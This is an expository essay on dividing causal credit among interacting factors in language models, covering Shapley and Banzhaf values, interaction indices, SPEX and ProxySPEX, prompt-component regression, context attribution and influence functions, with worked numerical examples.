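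Sober (2010, first published in 1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins with a case where we can say how much each cause contributed. A particle accelerates because of both gravity and an electrical force. Newton's law gives the acceleration that gravity alone would have produced, Coulomb's law does the same for the electrical force, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. We can work this out by examining that one particle. Sober contrasts this with the height of a corn plant. A plant with genes and no environment has no height at all, so we can only compare it with other plants.

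The developer's case falls between the two. Each factor can act without the other, but their separate effects add up to only 40 of the 70 points.

### Replies to the sceptics

Sesardic replies in *Heritability and Causality* (2022, originally a 1993 article) that the difficulties with interaction and with dependence on the population are "greatly exaggerated". Whether he is right about human traits depends on how strongly genes and environments interact, which is very hard to find out because, as Lewontin noted, nobody can raise the same human genotype in a variety of environments.

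This obstacle is much smaller for neural networks. A developer can run the same model with and without an instruction as often as necessary, and can train it with and without a set of documents if the compute allows. The value function is the norm of reaction, because it lists the outcome for every combination of factors. I think this resolves much of the complaint about populations, as long as the developer publishes the cells along with any variance shares. It doesn't resolve the complaint about mortar, because we can know all four cells exactly and still not know how to divide the 30 shared points.

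Another reply is that variance shares answer a legitimate question about why individuals differ. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, separates the causes of differences between individuals from the mechanisms that produce a trait in one individual. If a company wants to know why some of its deployed models misbehave more than others, the right population is the actual mix of models and prompts. For other purposes, the right population is less obvious. *Diversity and its causes* discusses whether it should be a uniform mix, a mix that suits the researcher's interests, or the mix that history happened to produce.

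Some of the commentary does not defend heritability. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, considers several of Lewontin's observations correct and still under-appreciated. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from "these plant varieties differ" to a hypothesis about which genes or soil conditions matter. The developer has the same problem, since "the documents" may be thousands of texts, and a 40-point effect doesn't show which of their properties is responsible.

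The developer can also ask only which factor matters more, rather than how much was due to each. Starting from neither factor, adding the instruction raises the rate by 20 points more than adding the documents does. Starting from both, removing the instruction lowers the rate by 20 points more than removing the documents does. With two factors, these comparisons always agree, because each equals the difference between the rate with only the instruction and the rate with only the documents. The developer can therefore rank the two factors without dividing the interaction. With three or more factors, the ranking can change with the starting point.

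Changing the scale sometimes makes the original question answerable too. On a log scale, the developer's two factors add. The rate doubles three times, and we can credit one doubling to the documents and two to the instruction, much as we separate the contributions of the forces on a particle. But physicists have independent reasons to add forces, while a developer who cares about the number of bad answers has no particular reason to add logarithms.

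### The Shapley value

Game theorists faced the same problem in deciding how the members of a coalition should divide their joint earnings, and Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. In attribution, the factors are the members, and f(S) is what the coalition S earns. We add the factors one at a time in some order and credit each with the change in f when it is added. The *Shapley value* of a factor is its average credit over all orders.

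| Order of arrival | Credit to documents | Credit to instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Documents first | 10 | 60 |
| Instruction first | 40 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 45 |

For n factors, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the factors in S arrive before i. Jiang gives an equivalent form that divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the factors in its set. The documents' share is their own 10 points plus half of the 30-point interaction, for a total of 25. The instruction's share is its own 30 points plus the other half, for a total of 45.

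The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the whole change, here 70 points.
- *Symmetry*: two factors that make the same difference to every set of other factors get equal credit.
- *Dummy*: a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if one score is the sum of two others, each factor's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.

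The proof shows where the equal split comes from. Any value function is a constant (the score with no factors present) plus a sum of pure interactions, where a single factor counts as an interaction with one member. Each interaction contributes its Möbius coefficient when all its members are present and nothing otherwise. For a pure interaction worth c among k factors, the dummy axiom gives nothing to the other factors, symmetry gives the members equal credit, and efficiency makes the credits add up to c, so each member gets c/k. By linearity, a factor's total credit is the sum of its shares from all the interactions.

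### Where the equal split comes from

The documents and the instruction are not symmetric in the developer's table as a whole, since one adds 10 points alone and the other adds 30. The proof can apply symmetry to the 30-point interaction only because linearity lets us consider that part separately.

Without the linearity axiom, other rules are possible. The developer could divide the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, which gives the documents 17.5 points in total and the instruction 52.5. This rule satisfies the other three axioms for this table. It gives the documents 25% of the rise, compared with 36% under the Shapley value and 33% on the log scale. All three figures come from the same four cells, and no further measurement of the model could show which is correct.

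Linearity is still desirable because it ensures that the credit for an average over many prompts equals the average of the credits for each prompt, which the proportional rule doesn't guarantee. That is a reason to adopt a convention for reporting credit, but it doesn't show that 15 of the 30 points belong to the documents.

The Shapley value also depends on how we count the factors. Suppose the documents come in two halves, and neither half has any effect without the other. If we treat the halves as separate factors, the Shapley value splits the three-way interaction of 30 points equally among the two halves and the instruction. Each half gets 5 + 10 = 15 points and the instruction gets 40. The documents' total rises from 25 to 30 only because we listed them as two factors.

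The *Banzhaf value* avoids this problem. It averages a factor's effect over all combinations of the other factors with equal weight, so it is the same as the main effect in a functional ANOVA with equal weights. Each half of the documents gets 12.5 points, so their total stays at 25. But the instruction gets 37.5, so the credits add up to only 62.5 of the 70-point rise.

The two values also average over different populations of combinations. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to combinations of each size, whereas the Banzhaf value gives every combination the same weight. In a prompt of 100 sentences, nearly all combinations contain around half the sentences. The Banzhaf value therefore describes a sentence's effect when about half the prompt is deleted, while the Shapley value gives considerable weight to nearly empty and nearly complete prompts.

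### Credit for groups

If dividing an interaction among its members is arbitrary, one could instead give the group its own score. A rule that does this is called an *interaction index*. With only two factors, all the indices below give the developer's pair a score of 30. With more factors, there are too many possible groups to report a score for each, so a researcher typically reports only single factors and pairs. The indices differ in how they assign larger interactions to those reported scores.

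Consider an invented prompt in which a behaviour occurs 60% of the time if three particular sentences are all present, and never otherwise. There is a single interaction, worth 60 points, and it involves all three sentences. If we report only singles and pairs, symmetry gives every single the same score s and every pair the same score p. Efficiency for groups requires all the reported scores to add up to the whole change, so

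3s + 3p = 60.

When we reported only single factors, the equation was 3s = 60, so s had to be 20. Now there are two unknowns and still only one equation, so the four basic axioms no longer determine a unique rule, and each index needs a further requirement.

| Index | Requirements besides linearity, symmetry and dummy | Each single | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursion; singles get Shapley values | 20 | 30 | 150 |
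| Banzhaf interaction | Recursion; singles get Banzhaf values | 15 | 30 | 135 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Efficiency; interaction distribution | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | Efficiency; best fit to the value function | −10 | 30 | 60 |

All four indices start from the four-cell difference for a pair, measured while some set T of other factors is present:

f(T with both) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T).

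For a pair's score, each index averages this difference over the possible sets T, but with different weights.

The *Shapley interaction index* treats the pair as a single player, puts the players in random order, and measures the difference with the factors that arrived before the pair present. Under its recursion axiom, a pair's score is the Shapley value of one member when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. In the developer's table, the documents are worth 40 points with the instruction and 10 without it, so the pair's score is 30. The *Banzhaf interaction index* satisfies the same axiom but weights all sets T equally. Its score for a pair is four times the pair's Fourier coefficient. It also satisfies a version of the property that kept the total for the two halves of the documents at 25 points.

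Neither index satisfies efficiency for groups. Shapley values for single factors already add up to the whole change, so the pair scores are in addition to it. In the three-sentence example, the credit adds up to 150 points for a 60-point effect. The scores can still be useful for comparing pairs, but we can't read them as parts of a total.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* restores efficiency by replacing recursion with an *interaction distribution* axiom, under which smaller groups inside a pure interaction receive credit from it only if they are of the largest size reported. When that size is pairs, each factor's single score is its effect when no other factors are present, and the pairs receive all the remaining credit. The 60 points are therefore divided among the three pairs.

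Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this gives too much credit to the largest groups. They start instead from the fact that Shapley values solve a regression problem. Among all additive scores that match f exactly when every factor is absent and when every factor is present, Shapley values give the best weighted least-squares fit to the combinations in between. *Faith-Shap* solves the same problem with terms added for pairs or larger groups, and Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index of this best-fit kind that satisfies all four basic axioms. If we drop efficiency and weight all combinations equally, we get a related index, Faith-Banzhaf.

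In the three-sentence example, we can predict the rate for any set of sentences by adding up the scores inside it. The true rate is zero for any one or two sentences. Faith-Shap predicts −10 for one sentence and −10 − 10 + 30 = 10 for two, while Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts zero for one but predicts 20 for two. Faith-Shap's squared errors add up to 600 and Shapley-Taylor's to 1,200, so Faith-Shap is the better predictor. But a reader could take its −10 to mean that each sentence suppresses the behaviour, which is false. The pair scores of 20 or 30 are also misleading, since no two sentences produce the behaviour on their own. If we also report triples, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both give 60 to the triple and zero to everything else, while the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices still give 30 to every pair.

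The indices can differ on whether a pair helps or hurts. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through lack of cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091 and the Banzhaf interaction index gives −0.113, both close to the intended −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1 and the Shapley interaction index gives zero.

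This happens because a pair's effect depends strongly on who else is there. With nobody else present, two people together make the task possible, and the four-cell difference is +1.9. With anyone else present, it is negative. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the case with nobody else present, the Shapley interaction index 10%, Faith-Shap about 5% and the Banzhaf interaction index 0.2%. Tsai and colleagues regard the negative answers as the intuitive ones. I agree if the question is about working groups of ordinary size, but someone who wants to know what gets the task started could reasonably prefer the positive one. When an interaction's sign varies with context, reporting the contexts separately is better than trusting any one average.

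Pair scores can be informative on real text. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model. The classifier rated the film review "I have Never forgot this movie" as positive. "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores individually, but the pair scored +0.818, the strongest interaction in the review.

### Interactions inside single scores

Most attribution methods don't mention interactions and give each input one number. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that these numbers usually contain interactions anyway. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around a baseline and sort the terms by which inputs they involve. Terms with one input make up its *independent effect*, and terms with several inputs make up their interaction effect,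 which equals the Möbius coefficient. They then prove that each of the fourteen methods computes a weighted sum:

score of input i = Σ (weight × independent effect) + Σ (weight × interaction effect).

The methods differ in the weights. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises study rooms by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the output is 5, the sum of an independent effect of 3 for the book and a three-way interaction of 2. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. *Occlusion*, which removes one input at a time and records the drop, gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. It counts the interaction three times, so its scores add up to 9.

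*Integrated Gradients*, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input, divides each interaction term according to the powers in it. For a term such as x²y, it gives two thirds to x and one third to y, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. Some other methods credit inputs for interactions that don't involve them. For example, when occlusion removes a whole patch of an image, it credits every pixel in the patch for interactions that may involve only neighbouring pixels.

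Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each independent effect only to its own input, and divide all of each interaction among its members alone. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and a few other methods meet these principles. But the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide x²y differently, so the principles rule out some bad divisions without selecting a single good one. This fits the sceptics' view fairly well.

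*Gradient×Input* multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, which people normally take at the actual input. For the study-room formula, this gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and lamp, the same scores as occlusion. These scores include the interaction because the gradient for the desk depends on whether the lamp and the book are present. Deng and colleagues classify the method as using independent effects only, which is true if we take the gradient at the baseline, where the scores are 3, 0 and 0.

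Deng and colleagues checked their formulas against the actual scores from seven of the methods, using quadratic functions and small networks trained on handwritten digits. The average errors were below 3%, even though they kept only first- and second-order terms. But they placed the baseline close to the input, where higher-order terms matter less, so the result mainly confirms the algebra and doesn't show that first- and second-order terms are enough for large networks.

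It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of any one score comes from an interaction. Suppose a second developer measures 10% with neither factor, 35% with the documents, 55% with the instruction and 80% with both. These effects add exactly, so there is no interaction. The Shapley values are still 25 for the documents and 45 for the instruction, the same as in the original table. But if both developers remove the documents from the model and keep the instruction, the rate falls by 25 points for the second developer and by 40 for the first.

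## How are interactions within a prompt found?

To check whether two particular sentences interact, a developer can run the model four times: with both sentences, with each alone and with neither. Finding which sentences to check is harder, because a prompt of 100 sentences contains about 79 million groups of up to five sentences, far too many to test one by one. Search methods avoid testing every group by making assumptions about which interactions are likely to exist.

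### Early detectors

Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu introduced in 2017, used the weights of a simple network to detect interactions, without running any ablations. Inputs can only interact if they meet at some unit inside the network, so the method scored a group of inputs by how strongly they all feed into the same unit and how much that unit affects the output. This suits a network in which each input has its own connections. But a transformer processes every word with the same weights, so the weights don't show which words of a particular prompt interact.

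Integrated Hessians, the path method of Janizek and colleagues, uses second derivatives and therefore needs access to the model's internals. Second derivatives are also slow to compute on long inputs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses them to score single tokens, took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds with a modest loss of quality, but it misses any interaction between passages that never share a window.

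Archipelago, published by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu in 2020, needs only the model's outputs. It computes the four-cell difference for every pair of inputs twice, once with all other inputs present and once with all of them absent, and then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. For a prompt of 100 sentences, this takes about 10,000 model calls.

An interaction index averages the four-cell difference over many contexts. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) avoids separate runs for each pair by rewriting the indices as weighted sums over all combinations of factors. The weight of a combination depends only on its size and on how many members of the group being scored it contains. One model call can therefore update the scores of all groups at once, and a random sample of combinations gives an unbiased estimate of each score.

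SHAP-IQ still keeps a separate score for every candidate group, and at about 20 factors it reaches the practical limit that Kang and colleagues describe. Twenty factors form about 22,000 groups of up to five, compared with 79 million for 100 factors. The estimates are also noisy. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the variance grows with the square of the model's output, and that the problem gets worse for larger groups. Fitting all the scores by regression is more accurate, but it takes too many model calls to be practical when there are many scores.

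### SPEX: measuring many interactions at once

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), Kang and colleagues' algorithm, finds interactions without keeping a list of candidates. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large (*sparsity*) and that the large ones involve few factors (*low degree*). If so, a developer can measure many coefficients together, because nearly all of them add almost nothing to the total.

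The most direct evidence for sparsity comes from inputs short enough to run every combination of words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, did this for multiple-choice questions and closely reproduced the models' outputs from the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions. They used both AND interactions, which need all of their words, and OR interactions, which need at least one. Including OR interactions favours sparsity, because a single one can describe ten interchangeable documents that would otherwise produce 1,023 nonzero Möbius coefficients. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds a similar concentration and lists conditions that guarantee it. One condition is that interactions above a certain size have no effect, which comes close to assuming low degree. The evidence for long prompts is indirect. A short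 list of interactions often predicts the model's output well on new masks.

To see how SPEX combines measurements, take the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". SPEX gives each word a random binary label. Suppose the labels are these:

| Her | acting | never | fails | to | impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 110 | 101 |

Six words can be masked in 64 ways, but SPEX uses the labels to choose only eight masks, one for each three-digit pattern. For the pattern 001, SPEX masks the words whose label has a 1 in the last place, which are "Her", "fails" and "impress". For a pattern with several 1s, it masks the words whose labels have a 1 in an odd number of those places.

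A Fourier transform of the eight scores gives eight totals, and each of the 64 coefficients contributes to exactly one of them. Adding the labels of the words in a group without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, gives the label of the total that the group's coefficient contributes to. For "never" and "fails", 100 + 011 = 111. Two other pairs, four triples and the full set of six words also contribute to the total for 111. If "never" and "fails" have the only large coefficient among these eight groups, the total is roughly equal to that coefficient.

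The total alone doesn't show which group produced it, so SPEX repeats the eight measurements with some of the words switched, hiding them where they were shown and showing them where they were hidden. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. The total for 111 changes sign when either "never" or "fails" is switched alone and barely changes when any other single word is, so the pair must be "never" and "fails".

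Switching one word at a time would take 100 repetitions for 100 words. In principle, about 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 79 million groups. SPEX comes close to this, with about 33 repetitions. It decides which words to switch together using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications.

The decoder starts from an empty group and treats each member of the real group as an error to correct. It can correct five errors in total, including any signs that noise has reversed. It can therefore correct two wrong signs if the group has three members, but none if it has five. SPEX relaxes this limit somewhat by giving less weight to measurements close to zero, whose signs are uncertain.

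Sometimes two large coefficients contribute to the same total. SPEX uses three independent sets of labels, so coefficients that share a total under one set usually contribute to different totals under another. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals under all three sets. This can leave another coefficient as the only large one in its total, and SPEX repeats the process until it can't identify any more.

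Kang and colleagues use eight-digit labels, which give 256 masks per set. Their formula gives about 25,500 model calls for 100 factors and about 38,000 for 1,000. Butler and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 calls for 100 factors and interactions among up to five of them.

On film reviews short enough for the older indices, SPEX was about as faithful as they were. On longer inputs, it was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each word a single score. Kang and colleagues also tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. People have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three marked sentences.

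Some of the same researchers earlier built an algorithm to search for a small number of large Möbius coefficients. Kang and colleagues report that this algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies small errors in measurements. SPEX avoids this by searching among Fourier coefficients, which it can then convert into Möbius coefficients or other indices.

### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

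Twenty thousand calls are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number by also assuming *hierarchy*, which means that an important group usually contains smaller important groups.

The algorithm first masks the prompt at random many times, with each factor equally likely to be kept or removed, and records the model's score for each mask. It then trains a proxy, which takes little compute to run, to predict the score from the mask. The proxy consists of decision trees, each of which makes its prediction through a series of checks, such as whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is present. *Gradient boosting* adds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

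ProxySPEX next calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. For example, a tree for the developer's invented table of documents and instruction might split on the documents first and the instruction second. At each split, ProxySPEX calculates the average of the two outcomes and half the difference between them, subtracting the "present" outcome from the "absent" one.

| Question | Absent | Present | Average | Half the difference |
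|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, without documents | 10 | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Instruction, with documents | 20 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Documents, using the averages above | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| Documents, using the half-differences above | −15 | −30 | −22.5 | 7.5 |

The last two rows contain the overall average of 37.5 and the coefficients for the documents (−12.5), the instruction (−22.5) and the pair (7.5). A direct calculation from the four cells gives the same values. When there are many trees, ProxySPEX adds up their coefficients and keeps only the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests on film reviews and captioned images. ProxySPEX also re-estimates these coefficients by regression on the original measurements if this improves predictions on data held back from the fit.

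Trees depend on hierarchy because, at each step, the algorithm adds the question that most reduces the error. Suppose five sentences matter only through whether an odd number of them is present. Asking about one, two, three or four of them doesn't reduce the error, so nothing guides the algorithm to these five sentences. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function made only of ten random five-way Fourier terms, on which the trees did badly. SPEX doesn't assume hierarchy, so in principle it can handle this kind of function.

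### How strong is the evidence for hierarchy?

To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues used SPEX to list the largest Fourier coefficients for a sample of film reviews and captioned images. They removed one member at a time from each group on the list and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were, a figure they call the *direct subset rate*.

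The rate can be high even without any hierarchy among the interactions. A single word always scores 100% if the overall average is on the list, because removing the word leaves the empty group. For example, a list with the average, 79 single words and 20 pairs made up of other words would score 80%. However, Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a group only if it can be built up one member at a time without leaving the list. This measure was close to 100%, so the pairs and larger groups did contain smaller groups that were also on the list.

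However, Fourier coefficients can form a hierarchy even when the parts of an interaction have no effect on their own. If a behaviour appears only when three particular sentences are all present, the coefficients for the triple, each pair and each single sentence all have size one eighth. The evidence therefore rules out patterns like the odd-or-even one, but not interactions among words that do nothing on their own. The two models tested, DistilBERT (a small text classifier) and CLIP (which matches images with captions), don't generate text.

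Hierarchy also doesn't help much with a rare trigger, such as ten sentences that must all be present. Only about five of 5,000 random masks would keep all ten, so finding the trigger would require masks that remove much less of the prompt.

### How well does the proxy work?

Butler and colleagues compared the algorithms on four datasets.

| Dataset | Factors | Factors per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
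| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | Sentences | 64–128 | Llama |
| DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a text) | Words | 256–512 | Llama |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

(Their main text names Llama models with 8 billion weights, while their appendix names one with 3 billion.)

ProxySPEX was compared with the LASSO, an additive method that fits a weighted sum of single factors and sets small weights to zero. The LASSO is a strong additive competitor, because Shapley values had an R² below zero on similar tasks, which is worse than always predicting the average. With budgets equivalent to 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 factors, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average. Its lead grew with the budget because the LASSO soon stopped improving. SPEX caught up with the LASSO only at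 the larger budgets. Removing the factors ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO selected.

On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because fitting its trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding. ProxySPEX also works on training examples and attention heads, since it requires only a value function.

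Thies and colleagues criticise ProxySPEX because the time it needs to extract coefficients can grow as 4 to the power of a tree's depth. It therefore has to use shallow trees, which reduces its accuracy somewhat. They also object that its results describe the trees, which may differ from the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction indices directly from the trees' leaves, which stays fast for deep trees. It can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. This is valid because the indices are linear, so the index for the model equals the index for the trees plus the index for the errors.

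The correction can make the result worse because its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of calls, for Shapley interactions of up to k factors among n. With triples among 100 factors, nᵏ⁻¹ is 10,000, so it takes far more than 10,000 calls to keep the variance low. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 factors.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP's reported errors were lower than those of ProxySPEX and the best regression method. The uncorrected version of ProxySHAP handled more than 1,000 factors. Many of the tests used boosted trees as the model being explained, which may favour a proxy made of trees, but the advantage remained on transformers and other kinds of model.

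### The trolley prompt

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might cause the reader physical strain. The model had to say whether it is true or false that the reader should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "true", but the model gave it only 8% of the time.

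The behaviour score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, attributed the largest share of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, which these words call to mind.

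In a 2026 post, Butler and colleagues describe a test of the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the error rate to nearly zero.

This is good evidence against blaming "trolley" alone, but it doesn't confirm the four-word explanation. If the error needed all four words, replacing "trolley" should have removed it. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would be informative, but the post doesn't report that test. If the error disappeared, those two words would explain it without "trolley". If it remained, either half of the group would be enough to cause the error. That would be redundancy, but the post calls the interaction a synergy. The post also doesn't give exact rates.

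The two tests also use different baselines, so they may not measure the same interaction. SPEX replaced words with a placeholder, which disrupts the story, while the other test replaced "trolley" with "tram", which fits the story almost as well.

### Small changes in wording

An interaction found in a prompt may change substantially after a trivial edit to the prompt. Qin and colleagues compared the interactions among the words of a question and its answer options before and after minor edits to the surrounding template, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". They called an interaction unstable if its sign reversed, or if its size more than doubled or fell by more than half. Even when the model gave the same answer both times, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable.

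In one example, the question was which animal does not lay eggs, and the edit changed the model's answer from right to wrong. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Part of this instability may come from the way Qin and colleagues measure interactions. An AND interaction among four words adds and subtracts 16 scores, so small changes in each score can build up into a large change in the result. This would fit their finding that interactions among many words are the least stable. The same weakness led Kang and colleagues to prefer Fourier coefficients. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to repeat a search under a few harmless rewordings before relying on an interaction it finds.

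### Designing the prompt as an experiment

A developer who writes the prompt can vary whole parts of it instead of masking words. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) assemble prompts from optional parts and run every combination, so each prompt consists of complete pieces of text that someone might actually include.

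Each prompt had one of seven instructions or none, then any selection from ten solved sums (five right and five wrong), and finally the question "3+2=". They ran the resulting 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The behaviour score was the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability after the question alone.

A weighted sum of the separate parts fitted fairly well, with an adjusted R² of 0.72 for Mistral and 0.76 for GPT-OSS. But it was badly wrong about the simplest prompt. The score for the question alone is 1 by definition, whereas the fitted sum gives 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS. It also predicts an impossible negative score for GPT-OSS when the prompt contains "Pretend you're a math expert" and the wrong example "1+3=2":

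3.324 − 3.057 − 0.745 = −0.478

Adding interactions among up to four examples raised R² to 0.85 for Mistral and 0.80 for GPT-OSS. These fits left out interactions between instructions and examples, although two of the instructions had by far the largest effects on GPT-OSS. When such an instruction pushes the score close to zero, a wrong example can't lower it much further, so some of the remaining error probably comes from the missing interactions.

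Lauziere and colleagues also built smaller models by adding terms one at a time, and considered an interaction only if all its smaller parts were already in the model. This imposes the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on. Nearly all the pairs they selected contained at least one wrong example. When both examples were wrong, the interaction was positive in 11 of 14 cases for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS. Wrong examples lower the score on their own, so two together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

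The results cover one very easy sum, with the examples always in the same order. Each further optional example doubles the number of prompts to run, so the method is better suited to checking a few parts the developer already suspects than to searching a long document.

### Long contexts and retrieved documents

A prompt may contain a long conversation or a set of retrieved documents. Many attribution methods for such prompts only score each part separately, and even these scores can be hard to estimate. ContextCite fits a sparse weighted sum to the model's output on randomly ablated contexts. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied it to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 ablations each. Sixty-four measurements can't determine 77 weights without assuming that most of them are zero, and including pairs would add another 2,926 weights. *Tokengeist* improved the results by working backwards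 through the conversation, from a passage to its sources and then to their sources.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to simultaneously estimate the effect of removing each passage alone. These estimates are useful when passages act separately, but two passages that state the same fact can both score near zero.

Another approach is to shorten the context first. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses a proxy model to select the relevant part of a long context, then scores the individual features of that part with the target model. The selection step could miss an interaction by discarding a passage that matters only in combination with another.

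Retrieved documents often overlap because they answer the same query. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for them, which is feasible only when there are few documents. One step treats the documents as independent, which is admittedly unrealistic.

*MaxShapley* (2025) accounts for overlap between sources. It splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is its highest rating on each point, added up over all points. If two sources fully support the same point, they are worth 1 together and the Shapley value gives each of them half. This structure makes the Shapley values easy to compute exactly. But it can't represent synergy, because the higher of two ratings can never exceed their sum. It therefore misses cases where an answer depends on combining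 facts from two documents, as in HotpotQA. The ratings also measure how well a source supports the answer, not how the model's output would change without it.

A document can also repeat a fact the model learned in training. Deleting the document then changes the output little, so it gets a low score even though it contains the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends ContextCite and three other methods to detect this case by also measuring how well the model can produce its answer without any context.

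## How do training examples interact?

Most methods estimate the effect of removing training examples without retraining the network, because retraining takes so much computation. They usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its individual examples, which ignores any interaction between them.

### The influence function

The influence function uses two linear approximations, one for how the weights depend on the data and one for how the behaviour score depends on the weights. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation.

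Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give each example in a group S a little extra weight ε in the training loss. The minimum moves, but the gradient at the new minimum is still zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

H · (dθ/dε) + (sum of gᵢ over S) = 0,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the weights. The weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ. Each example counts for 1/N of the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes the group. If the weights keep moving at the same rate all the way there, they shift by

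(1/N) Σ uᵢ, with uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ.

The second step multiplies this shift by the slope of the behaviour score f:

f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇f · uᵢ.

uᵢ does not depend on which other examples are in the group, so the estimate for the group is the sum of the estimates for each example, as with any first-order method.

A toy model shows how far off the sum of individual influences can be. The model has one weight, θ, and its loss on a training value x is ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the average of the values. With five examples at 0 and five at 2, θ is 1. The behaviour score is the loss on a test value of 2, which is 0.5. The Hessian H is 1, and each example at 2 has a gradient of −1. The influence function predicts that removing one of these examples shifts θ by −0.1 and raises the test loss by 0.1. For all five, it predicts a shift of −0.5 and a rise of 0.5. Retraining without all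 five actually shifts θ by −1 and raises the test loss by 1.5.

Retraining on the five zeros gives θ = 0 and a test loss of 2, so the true rise is 1.5, three times the estimate. Better estimates for single examples would not help much, because retraining without one of the 2s raises the loss by 0.117, and five times that is only 0.59. Any 2s that remain keep θ above 0, so each removal raises the loss more than the one before.

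### Removing whole groups

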